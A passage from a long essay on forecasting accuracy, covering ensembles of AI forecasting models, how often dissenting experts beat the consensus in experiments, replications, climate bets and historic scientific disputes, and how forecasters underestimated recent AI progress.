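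They then removed each model in turn and looked for the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where forecasting 50% on every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6 points, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. As described earlier, a less accurate forecaster can deserve weight because its errors are different.

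The size of these effects is uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues picked the best of 101 teams using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, so some of its advantage is probably luck. They consider the order of the models' contributions more reliable than the exact figures. The maker of the best open-source bot in the spring Metaculus tournament had the same idea, and included Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with those of other models.

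Programs that share a base model are likely to overlap even more. Aitchison and colleagues found that a second forecast from the same model adds only a fraction of what a forecast from a different, equally skilled model would. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which discussing a question made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of identical ones.

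The leading bots seem to have this weakness. Metaculus surveyed the bot makers after the spring tournament, and all ten of the highest-placed respondents outside its own staff had used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts. Nine had used GPT-5.4. Agreement among ten such bots may therefore be closer to one forecast repeated with different searches and prompts than to ten independent forecasts. Those differences can still help. Small teams scored slightly better than the best single bot, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

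Giving each copy different information may work better. The same survey reports that models with separate evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more than models that shared the same evidence. A crowd of people can also lose its variety if everyone consults the same model. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The study had only about a one in four chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and it covered a period when far fewer forecasters used AI than do now.

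## Minority views in scientific disputes

Scientists who disagree seldom write down probabilities and a deadline, so a dispute can go on for decades with no way to tell which side is ahead. In a few areas, however, researchers have collected predictions before anyone knew the results, so it is possible to count how often a minority was right.

### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, to forecast the results of an online experiment. Nearly 10,000 people had ten minutes to press two keys alternately, and scored a point for each pair of presses. Different groups had different incentives, such as a small payment, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people's scores. The academics saw the average scores of three groups and predicted those of the other 15.

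The average forecast missed by 94 points on a typical treatment, and individual forecasts missed by 169. Over all 15 treatments, the average was more accurate than 96% of the academics. On a typical single treatment, though, about 37% of them beat the average, and on seven of the 15 treatments most of them did. The table shows some of this variation.

| Incentive | Actual score | Average forecast | Academics who beat the average |
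|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,907 | 1,894 | 4% |
| A request to try as hard as possible | 1,740 | 1,757 | 5% |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 1,657 | 44% |
| 40 cents for scoring at least 2,000 | 2,136 | 1,955 | 62% |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 2,057 | 67% |

For the 4-cent payment, a minority of very low forecasts pulled down the average. Anyone who beat the average must have forecast more than 2,057, so at least two-thirds of the academics were above it, and the median would have been more accurate.

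The academics who beat the average on one treatment were usually not the ones who beat it on the next. Neither eminence nor specialist knowledge helped identify the better forecasters. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. People with more citations did no better than people with fewer, although the academics had expected their most cited colleagues to do well. Those who had published on the topic of a treatment did not predict its result better than others.

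A short test worked better. Forecasters who were accurate about the 4-cent payment, which required little psychological insight, tended to be accurate about the other treatments too. In an earlier version of the study, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) estimated that academic experts who were 100 points closer on that treatment were about 9 points closer on the others, compared with 30 points for other forecasters. The gain is small among experts because most of them were already fairly good.

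These forecasts took only a few minutes each and concerned an artificial task, so specialists may have had little chance to use what they knew. But in *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A dissenting scientist's confidence is therefore no reason to believe them, at least about experiments of this kind.

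Another study, *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, allows a rough estimate of how often a lone dissenter is right. In it, 863 academic experts predicted the effects of policies that researchers were testing in randomised experiments. Individual experts picked the better of two policies 65% of the time, while the average forecast of 30 experts picked it 86% of the time. The upper limit for a dissenter assumes that the expert is right every time the crowd is wrong, which is 14% of all comparisons. The expert's errors, 35% of comparisons, would then all come when the crowd is right. The two would disagree on 49% of comparisons, and the expert would be right in 14 of those 49, or 29%. If the expert is right only half the time when the crowd is wrong, the figure falls to 20%.

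### Predicting which findings will replicate

Researchers have also forecast whether other people's published findings will hold up when someone repeats the study. A replication normally counts as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined forecasts from four projects that repeated 103 studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The forecasters, mainly academics, first answered a survey and then traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the market price was correct for 73% of the findings and the average survey answer for 66%. Both methods overestimated how many findings would replicate. Only 49% did, while the average market price was 63%.

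Someone who bet against the market on every finding would have been right 27% of the time, and more often when doubting a finding than when defending one. Traders collectively expected 31 findings to fail, and only three of those replicated, so someone who defended them would have been right about 10% of the time. Of the 72 findings that traders expected to replicate, 25 failed, so a sceptic would have been right about 35% of the time. Some of those failures may have been false negatives, because two of the projects used samples that could miss a real but smaller effect.

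Later results are similar. In Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, the market and the survey were each right on 18 of 28 classic findings (64%). That is hardly better than the 16 they would have got right by predicting that every finding would replicate. Forecasts in SCORE, a much bigger American programme, were more accurate. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% and 78% for two sets of human forecasts, each by its best-performing measure. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* explains that one set came from structured group discussions and the other from surveys and markets. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since 55% of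 the 274 claims in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) replicated.

Much of this skill seems to come from noticing weak evidence. Gordon and colleagues found that results with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and other results 28%. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.) Those rates imply that a rule of trusting only the results with low p-values would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the market. The market's prices were still more informative than the rule, because they also distinguished likely successes from very likely ones. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, people without a doctorate in psychology were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they were told how strong the original evidence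 was. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared a purely statistical measure with market prices on 70 studies, and found that the measure matched the actual replication rates better because the prices were too optimistic.

A sceptic who cites a weak p-value is using evidence to which the crowd usually gives too little weight. Someone defending a doubted finding would need equally concrete evidence.

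### Forecasts of global temperature

In one climate science dispute, both sides made predictions about the same measurements. The mainstream forecast was warming of about 0.2°C per decade, as in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. *Don't climate bet against the house* (Gavin, 2021), a post on a website run by climate scientists, reports that 2011–2020 was on average 0.21°C warmer than the previous decade in one of the main data sets.

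Critics of the mainstream rarely made forecasts specific enough to score. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts critics of climate science, found none from before 2000 for its *Comparing Global Temperature Predictions*, and reconstructed one for the physicist Richard Lindzen from remarks he made in 1989. The site's selection may not be neutral, but the forecasts it found are far from the measurements. According to dana1981 (2011), a contributor to the site, the geologist Don Easterbrook had been predicting imminent cooling since 1998. John McLean expected temperatures in 2011 to return to the level of 1956. Syun-Ichi Akasofu did best, with a forecast of 0.5°C of warming over the century, or 0.05°C per decade. By the midpoint rule, his forecast would have beaten the mainstream one if the world had warmed by less than 0.125°C per decade, but it warmed by about 0.2°C.

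Mainstream forecasts sometimes overestimated warming. Skeptical Science acknowledges that the climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 projection was slightly too warm. The IPCC's 1990 forecast was also too high, and in 1995 the panel cut it sharply, mainly because it now allowed for the cooling effect of particles in the air. *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007* judges the 1995 forecast "spot on", although the forecast began in 1990 and so covered some years that had already passed. Someone who predicted in 1990 that the world would warm more slowly than the IPCC expected would probably have beaten the consensus, but the critics who predicted cooling were too far off to do so.

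Some critics also bet money on their opinions. The table lists six bets with known results.

| Bet | Critic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $100, made in 1989, on a record global temperature within three years | Hugh Ellsaesser | Lost in 1990 |
| $10,000, made in 2005, on 2012–17 being warmer than 1998–2003 | Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev | Lost, but have not paid |
| £100, made in 2008, on a record within four years | David Whitehouse | Won |
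| £1,000 each, on 2015 being warmer than 2008 | Ian Plimer and Alan Rudge | Lost |
| Donations to charity, on 2011–20 being warmer than 2001–10 | Pierre Gosselin and his readers | Lost, and many have not paid |
| Dinners, on each year's temperature compared with the 2001–10 average | Joe Bastardi | Owes four or five dinners |

The climate scientist James Annan was on the mainstream side of the $10,000 bet. Waldman (2018), in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*, points out that Annan gave the critics an advantage because the base period included 1998, an unusually hot year. The two periods are 14 years apart, so a trend of 0.2°C per decade implies a difference of 0.28°C. The figures in *Climate bets* (2018) give an actual difference of 0.25°C. Annan also took the mainstream side of the bet with Plimer and Rudge, members of a British group that rejects mainstream climate science.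 Physics Today's *Two UK climate-denying advocacy group members lose climate change bet* (2016) reports the result.

Whitehouse won a bet with Annan over a much shorter period, that the HadCRUT3 temperature record would show no new high before 2012 (Hunt, 2012, *How the BBC’s More or Less confused the realities of climate change*). According to Skeptical Science, Annan had put the chance of a new high at 87.5%, so his loss, a one-in-eight event by that estimate, was not very surprising. Annan notes in *Whitehouse bet* (2012) that two other data sets did show a record. The expected warming over four years is only 0.08°C, which a single cool year can easily hide.

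The same problem affected a bet that the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong proposed to Al Gore in 2007. Armstrong forecast no change in temperature and wanted to score the bet each month by whether the measurements were closer to his forecast or to warming of 0.3°C per decade. After a year, the two forecasts differed by only 0.03°C, so the early results depended mostly on the weather. Gavin writes that by 2020 the satellite record Armstrong had chosen showed a trend of more than 0.3°C per decade, yet Armstrong was still narrowly ahead on his own count.

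Six bets are too few to give a rate, and the critics who agreed to them were not a random sample. Waldman reports that seven others declined Annan's offer. Lindzen would have accepted only at odds of 50 to 1, winning $10,000 if temperatures fell and paying $200 if they rose. That bet breaks even if the chance of cooling is about 2% (200/10,200). Everyone wants favourable odds, so this doesn't prove that Lindzen thought cooling was that unlikely, but he was not willing to risk much on it. The list also depends on who compiled it. Gavin's article leaves out the bet that Whitehouse won, which a reader mentions in the comments.

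Dissenters who predicted faster change than the consensus also lost bets. William Connolley, a climate scientist, won several against people who expected Arctic sea ice to collapse much sooner than the trend implied.

### Four disputes that ended

The best-known scientific dissenters disagreed with their colleagues about how the world works, and nobody tracked their accuracy at the time. The table lists four such disputes, and the minority prevailed in two of them.

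| Minority view | When it became prominent | Decisive evidence | Time until most specialists agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continents move | 1912–15 | Magnetic patterns on the sea floor | About 50 years |
| Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers | 1983–84 | Trials of antibiotics | About 10 years |
| Fusion can happen in a jar at room temperature | 1989 | Failed attempts to repeat it | Less than a year |
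| HIV does not cause AIDS | 1987 | Comparisons of infected and uninfected people, and drug trials | Never persuaded them; clear refutation within about 10 years |

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. This explained why coastlines on opposite sides of the Atlantic fit together and why their rocks and fossils match. He also made a measurable prediction, calculating from old longitude records that Greenland was moving away from Europe by many metres a year. The real movement is about two centimetres a year, far too little for the instruments of his time to detect. Wegener was right that the continents move, but geologists who put the rate at zero were much closer to the true figure than he was.

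Opposition was strong, especially in the United States, but geologists in the southern hemisphere, who could see the matching rocks, were more sympathetic. Critics were right that Wegener's proposed forces were much too weak to move a continent. But they had no direct evidence that continents stay still, and their own explanation of the fossils relied on land bridges that had since sunk without trace. A good test had to wait for surveys of the ocean floor. In 1963, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new sea floor forms along underwater ridges and records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. Since the field reverses from time to time, the two sides of a ridge should have matching magnetic stripes. Surveys published in 1966 found them, and most earth scientists changed their minds within a few years.

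The dispute about ulcers was shorter because doctors could test the claim themselves. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, working in Perth, found a spiral bacterium in nearly all their patients with duodenal ulcers, and proposed that it caused the disease. Most specialists blamed stomach acid and thought bacteria could not survive in it. If Marshall and Warren were right, killing the bacteria should stop ulcers from coming back. In a trial they published with colleagues in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 21% of patients whose infection cleared and 84% of those whose infection persisted. Larger and better trials followed, and in 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

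Marshall is famous for drinking a culture of the bacteria in 1984, but this gave him an inflamed stomach, not an ulcer, so it was much weaker evidence than the trials. The consensus he opposed had strong support on one point, that drugs that reduce acid heal ulcers, but few people had looked carefully for bacteria. The physician Kimball Atwood has argued that the story of a profession that refused to listen is largely a myth, because other researchers soon began to test the idea.

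In March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. If they were right, other laboratories should have found the same heat, along with the neutrons and other products that fusion gives off. Many tried within weeks. A few reported success, but some of those withdrew their claims, and careful experiments at leading laboratories found nothing. By November, a panel of the US Department of Energy had concluded that there was no convincing evidence. In this case, the consensus rested on decades of measurements of fusion, which implied that a reaction on the scale Fleischmann and Pons claimed should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby.

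Peter Duesberg, a respected virologist at Berkeley, argued from 1987 that HIV was harmless and that drug use and other causes explained AIDS. The view that HIV caused AIDS was then only about three years old, but there was already strong evidence for it, including from patients who had caught the virus through blood transfusions. People with haemophilia provided a good test because they all needed treatments made from donated blood, but only some of the blood carried HIV. In 1995, Sarah Darby and colleagues reported that 8 in every 1,000 British patients with severe haemophilia had died each year before the epidemic. The rate stayed at 8 for those without HIV, but by 1991–92 it had reached 81 for those with it. From 1996, combinations of drugs against the virus sharply reduced deaths from AIDS, which would make no sense if the virus were harmless. The South African government under Thabo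 Mbeki still delayed treatment, partly because of doubts that HIV caused AIDS, and Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

The two minority views that won, continental drift and the bacterial cause of ulcers, challenged positions that specialists had tested little. Geologists had not measured whether continents move, and few ulcer specialists had tried antibiotics. The two that lost, cold fusion and the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, contradicted stronger evidence. Physicists had measured fusion many times, and doctors could already trace AIDS through infected blood. Most specialists were confident in all four cases, so their confidence didn't show which side was right. The effect of antibiotics on ulcers later held up in stricter trials, while the heat from cold fusion disappeared with better equipment. But someone choosing four cases can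 make almost any pattern appear, and it would be easy to find others that fit less well.

### The missing denominator

To know how often scientific dissenters are right, we would need to divide the number of successful dissents by the number of all dissents. Nobody has counted all the dissents, and most failed theories leave behind only a few unread papers or nothing at all. People who defend an unpopular theory often point out that scientists also laughed at Wegener, but this ignores the dissenters who were laughed at and were wrong.

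Selective memory can greatly inflate the success rate in a list of famous dissenting theories. Suppose scientists seriously proposed 1,000 dissenting theories and 20 were right. If historians remember 15 of those 20 and only 10 of the other 980, then 60% of the remembered theories were right, although the true rate is 2%. The remembered rate would also be 60% if 200 of the 1,000 had been right and historians still remembered 15 correct theories and 10 wrong ones. Judging dissenters by the famous cases is like judging a forecaster by one famous success.

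Some correct dissents are missing as well. John Lykoudis, a doctor in the Greek town of Missolonghi, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, more than 20 years before Warren and Marshall's work. He could not get his results published, and a disciplinary committee fined him. His colleagues had some reason for doubt because he had no controlled trial. Few people would know his name if Warren and Marshall had not later been proved right, and we can't tell how many similar cases have been forgotten.

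Estimating how often dissenters are right requires a list of questions compiled before the answers were known. The studies of experiments and replications provide such lists, and in them a lone dissenter was right perhaps 10% to 35% of the time. But these studies cover modest questions, such as which of two policies works better. A theory that would overturn a large part of physics conflicts with far more evidence, so its chance of being right should be much lower.

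### Whether a strong consensus is ever overturned

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that no scientific claim has been overturned after meeting two conditions. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to state the claim as a fact, without qualifications, and they must belong to a large, international and diverse community. He concludes that we should expect claims that meet both conditions to last. A typical example is that smoking causes cancer.

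Vickers also gives a reason to expect this. Scientists have different training, rivalries and interests, and anyone who refuted an accepted fact would become famous. A community like that will reach 95% agreement only if the evidence is overwhelming. Outsiders usually can't weigh all the evidence, so Vickers thinks they should look at how scientists judge it. He examines continental drift at length because it seems to be a counterexample, and concludes that the belief in fixed continents never had the required support.

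One objection to Vickers's 95% standard is that historians have to guess how strong an old consensus was, because nobody surveyed geologists in 1925, for example. They can always decide that an overturned consensus must have fallen short of 95%, so no past case can refute the standard. It is easier to test on claims that scientists agree on now, but that test will take a long time.

Some historical cases also come close to the standard. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists accepted that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and textbooks stated it as fact. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan then used a better method and counted 46. Vickers could reply that few people had made the count and the rest were repeating it, so the agreement was much weaker than it looked. That is reasonable, but it means a reader has to find out how many scientists checked a claim for themselves, which a survey of opinion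 alone won't show.

Newton's law of gravity is a harder case to dismiss. In 1850 almost every physicist would have called it an established fact, but Einstein later replaced it. The law is still an excellent approximation, and the community of physicists was small and far from diverse, but Vickers himself accepts that fundamental physics is especially vulnerable to alternatives that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks the problem is more general. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, only for a later generation to think of a better one. Even a diverse community can fail to think of the better theory, just as a panel of economists can share an error.

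If we checked 30 claims that clearly met the standard and found that none had been overturned, the true rate at which such claims are overturned could still be close to 10%, because a 10% rate would produce that result about 4% of the time. With 300 claims, the upper limit would be about 1%. Large international scientific communities are also fairly recent, so many of the facts they agree on have had only a few decades to be overturned.

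Despite these objections, "almost never" seems about right for claims that many independent groups have tested directly. That estimate applies to fewer disputes than people on either side tend to assume. Nearly all climate scientists agree that greenhouse gases are warming the planet, but they agree much less on how much the sea will rise by 2100. Someone who dissents on sea level rise isn't opposing the kind of consensus Vickers describes.

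### When expert assessments are too cautious

Official assessments of uncertain questions can also lean predictably toward caution. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists tend to understate how bad climate change may get. Scientists value restraint and fear that colleagues will think them alarmist, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a less dramatic one. An assessment may become even more cautious when many authors have to agree on it and governments approve its summary line by line.

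Sea level is their best example. In 2001 the IPCC's central projections implied a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year in the period just beginning, but satellites measured about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. The panel's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because scientists could not yet model it well. The report said so, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the upper limit. The next report, in 2013, included an estimate for ice flow and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres.

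In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne, although there was little evidence either way. In July, 239 scientists supported an appeal to take airborne infection seriously, and over the following year the organisation gradually accepted that the virus spreads through the air. It had denied the risk because there was no proof, when the cautious policy would have been to assume the risk was real.

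Experts don't always err towards caution. The IPCC forecast too much warming in 1990, and in its 2007 report it wrongly warned that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. DellaVigna and Vivalt showed that forecasters of social science experiments usually expect larger effects than researchers find. Forecasters of replications are also too optimistic. The bias seems to depend on which mistake would embarrass forecasters more. A panel has reason to avoid alarming claims if it has to defend every sentence in public, but a researcher filling in an anonymous survey about a colleague's experiment has no such reason.

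Readers can sometimes see the caution in the assessment itself. If a panel says it left out a process because nobody can measure it well, it has in effect counted that process as zero in its central figure. A dissenter who makes even a rough estimate of the process may then be closer to the truth. In 2007, including such an estimate would have raised the sea level forecast, though the direction of the change was easier to know than the amount.

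## Forecasts of AI progress: which minorities were right

Expert forecasts of AI have also tended to be too cautious, at least about what AI systems would be able to do. Many included a date and a score, and enough of those dates have now passed to compare the people who expected fast progress with those who doubted it.

### The 2022 tournament

In the second half of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers were mainly interested in long-run dangers such as human extinction, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

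Four of these questions were about AI test results. Three involved MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An AI did so in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

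| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The domain experts did better, but neither group gave any of the four results more than a 50% chance, so anyone who did was disagreeing with both groups.

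Over all 38 questions, however, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Climate technology is probably part of the reason, because both groups were too optimistic about it, and the experts more so. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, but their greater optimism was justified only for AI.

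Individual forecasters also did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The tournament's median forecast may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules, so this is only weak evidence that extending the trend works for AI test scores.

Experts have not always predicted AI progress better than other forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began in 2021. Forecasters predicted how AI models would score on tests such as MATH and MMLU. They underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

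Many of the tournament's remaining questions are due to be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey from around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. AI Digest ran the survey and drew most of the respondents from its newsletter and social media posts.

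| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
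| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two of the benchmarks and fairly close on two more. Timing helped, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%, leaving later respondents much less progress to predict.

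Respondents were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but many expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

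Since 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has conducted monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the experts' forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies.

Todd (2026), a member of the panel, compares its forecasts and his own with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He recalls forecasting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so Todd was right to expect a higher score than most of the panel did, but his forecast was still far too low. Months before he made it, the typical AI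 Digest respondent had already forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

The panel also expected time horizons to grow too slowly. The research organisation METR estimates the longest software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

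The experts' median implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. A few weeks earlier, a small group of forecasters who expected faster progress had published shorter doubling times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated four months and Eli Lifland four and a half. Doubling every four months would take the horizon to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's own forecast of 6 hours. In October, Todd judged his forecast to be on track.

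Forecasters were furthest off on research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

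LEAP's forecasts were only slightly closer than the researchers'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. Their median forecast gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel about test scores, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had doubted that an AI able to solve hard problems with known answers would also have new ideas.

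Todd gives two other reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% over some period, a comparable improvement from 10% would bring it to 20%, but someone who adds the same two points would expect only 12%.

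Forecasters who expected a slowdown had respectable arguments. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, explained why many forecasters had become less bullish during 2025. New training methods had made models much better at mathematics and programming, but not at messier tasks such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the gains seemed to come from giving models longer to think, and there were too few computer chips to keep increasing thinking time. Wiblin doubted his own explanation, because AI companies had always found something else to scale up. By April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that programming agents had improved faster than they had expected. A specific argument against the trend therefore does not guarantee a good forecast, even if it is correct about each method separately.

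### The same forecast in different groups

The AI Digest respondents looked accurate partly because the survey drew people who expected faster AI progress than other groups did. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. On a similar question, the 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a 50% chance by 2047. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters was 2047.

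Wiblin reports that the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. Metaculus, LEAP and AI Digest used different definitions, so their dates aren't strictly comparable. But a forecast of 2032 made in early 2026 would have been 18 years earlier than that of LEAP's experts, about two years earlier than Metaculus's and two years later than the typical AI Digest respondent's.

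A group can also move towards a dissenter who has not changed their mind. The median forecast in the 2023 survey of researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. A researcher who said 2047 in 2022 was 13 years earlier than the median then, but matched it a year later. Superforecasters have moved as well. They were less optimistic about AI than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but in spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably by 2028, while LEAP's experts said 2030.

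Eliezer Yudkowsky bet Paul Christiano, a fellow AI safety researcher, that an AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it at 8%. Yudkowsky won, but the result is only weak evidence that his estimate was better, because it was only about twice Christiano's. Christiano's 8% was nearly the same as the domain experts' estimate in the tournament and more than three times the superforecasters'. He was the sceptic in this bet, but against a superforecaster he would have been the optimist and would probably have won.

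We also need to know what a group's consensus figure measures before we can tell who disagrees with it. LEAP's organisers at first presented 23% as the chance that experts gave to rapid AI progress. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* was clarified to say that respondents had predicted what share of the panel would later describe progress as rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a 40% chance therefore can't tell from the 23% figure how far their forecast is from the panel's.

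### Many results, one trend

Counting each of these test scores as a separate win for people who expected fast progress would overstate their success, because a better model usually does better at mathematics, programming and computer use at once. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in its review are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability.

Suppose progress in a given year is equally likely to be faster or slower than people expect. In a fast year, each of 12 benchmarks has a 90% chance of beating its median forecast, and in a slow year each has a 10% chance. Someone who knows nothing about AI and always bets on fast progress will win on at least 10 of the 12 benchmarks about 44% of the time. If the results were 12 independent coin tosses, this would happen only 2% of the time. Any two results have a correlation of 0.64, so by the earlier formula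 for correlated errors, the 12 results are worth about one and a half independent tests.

The same problem affects the comparison between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but only if the four results were independent. If instead a single trend decided all four, the chance of them all happening is just the chance of the least likely one, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. That ratio is less than 4 to 1, and the right figure is probably closer to it than to 65 to 1. This is a reason, though not an overwhelming one, to give the experts more weight on AI.

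Waiting another year helps less than it seems, because a trend that surprised people in 2025 may still surprise them in 2026. Questions that depend on something other than that trend are more useful. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were far too low for revenue but too high for public concern, so someone who simply believed that AI was moving faster than people thought would not have gotten both right.

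Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group made higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their similar accuracy is not very surprising, because the survey covered one year and few independent questions. People may also expect AGI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. For example, Ege Erdil, one of the better-known people with long timelines, thinks benchmark scores are a poor measure of how close AGI is.

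### The records of named forecasters

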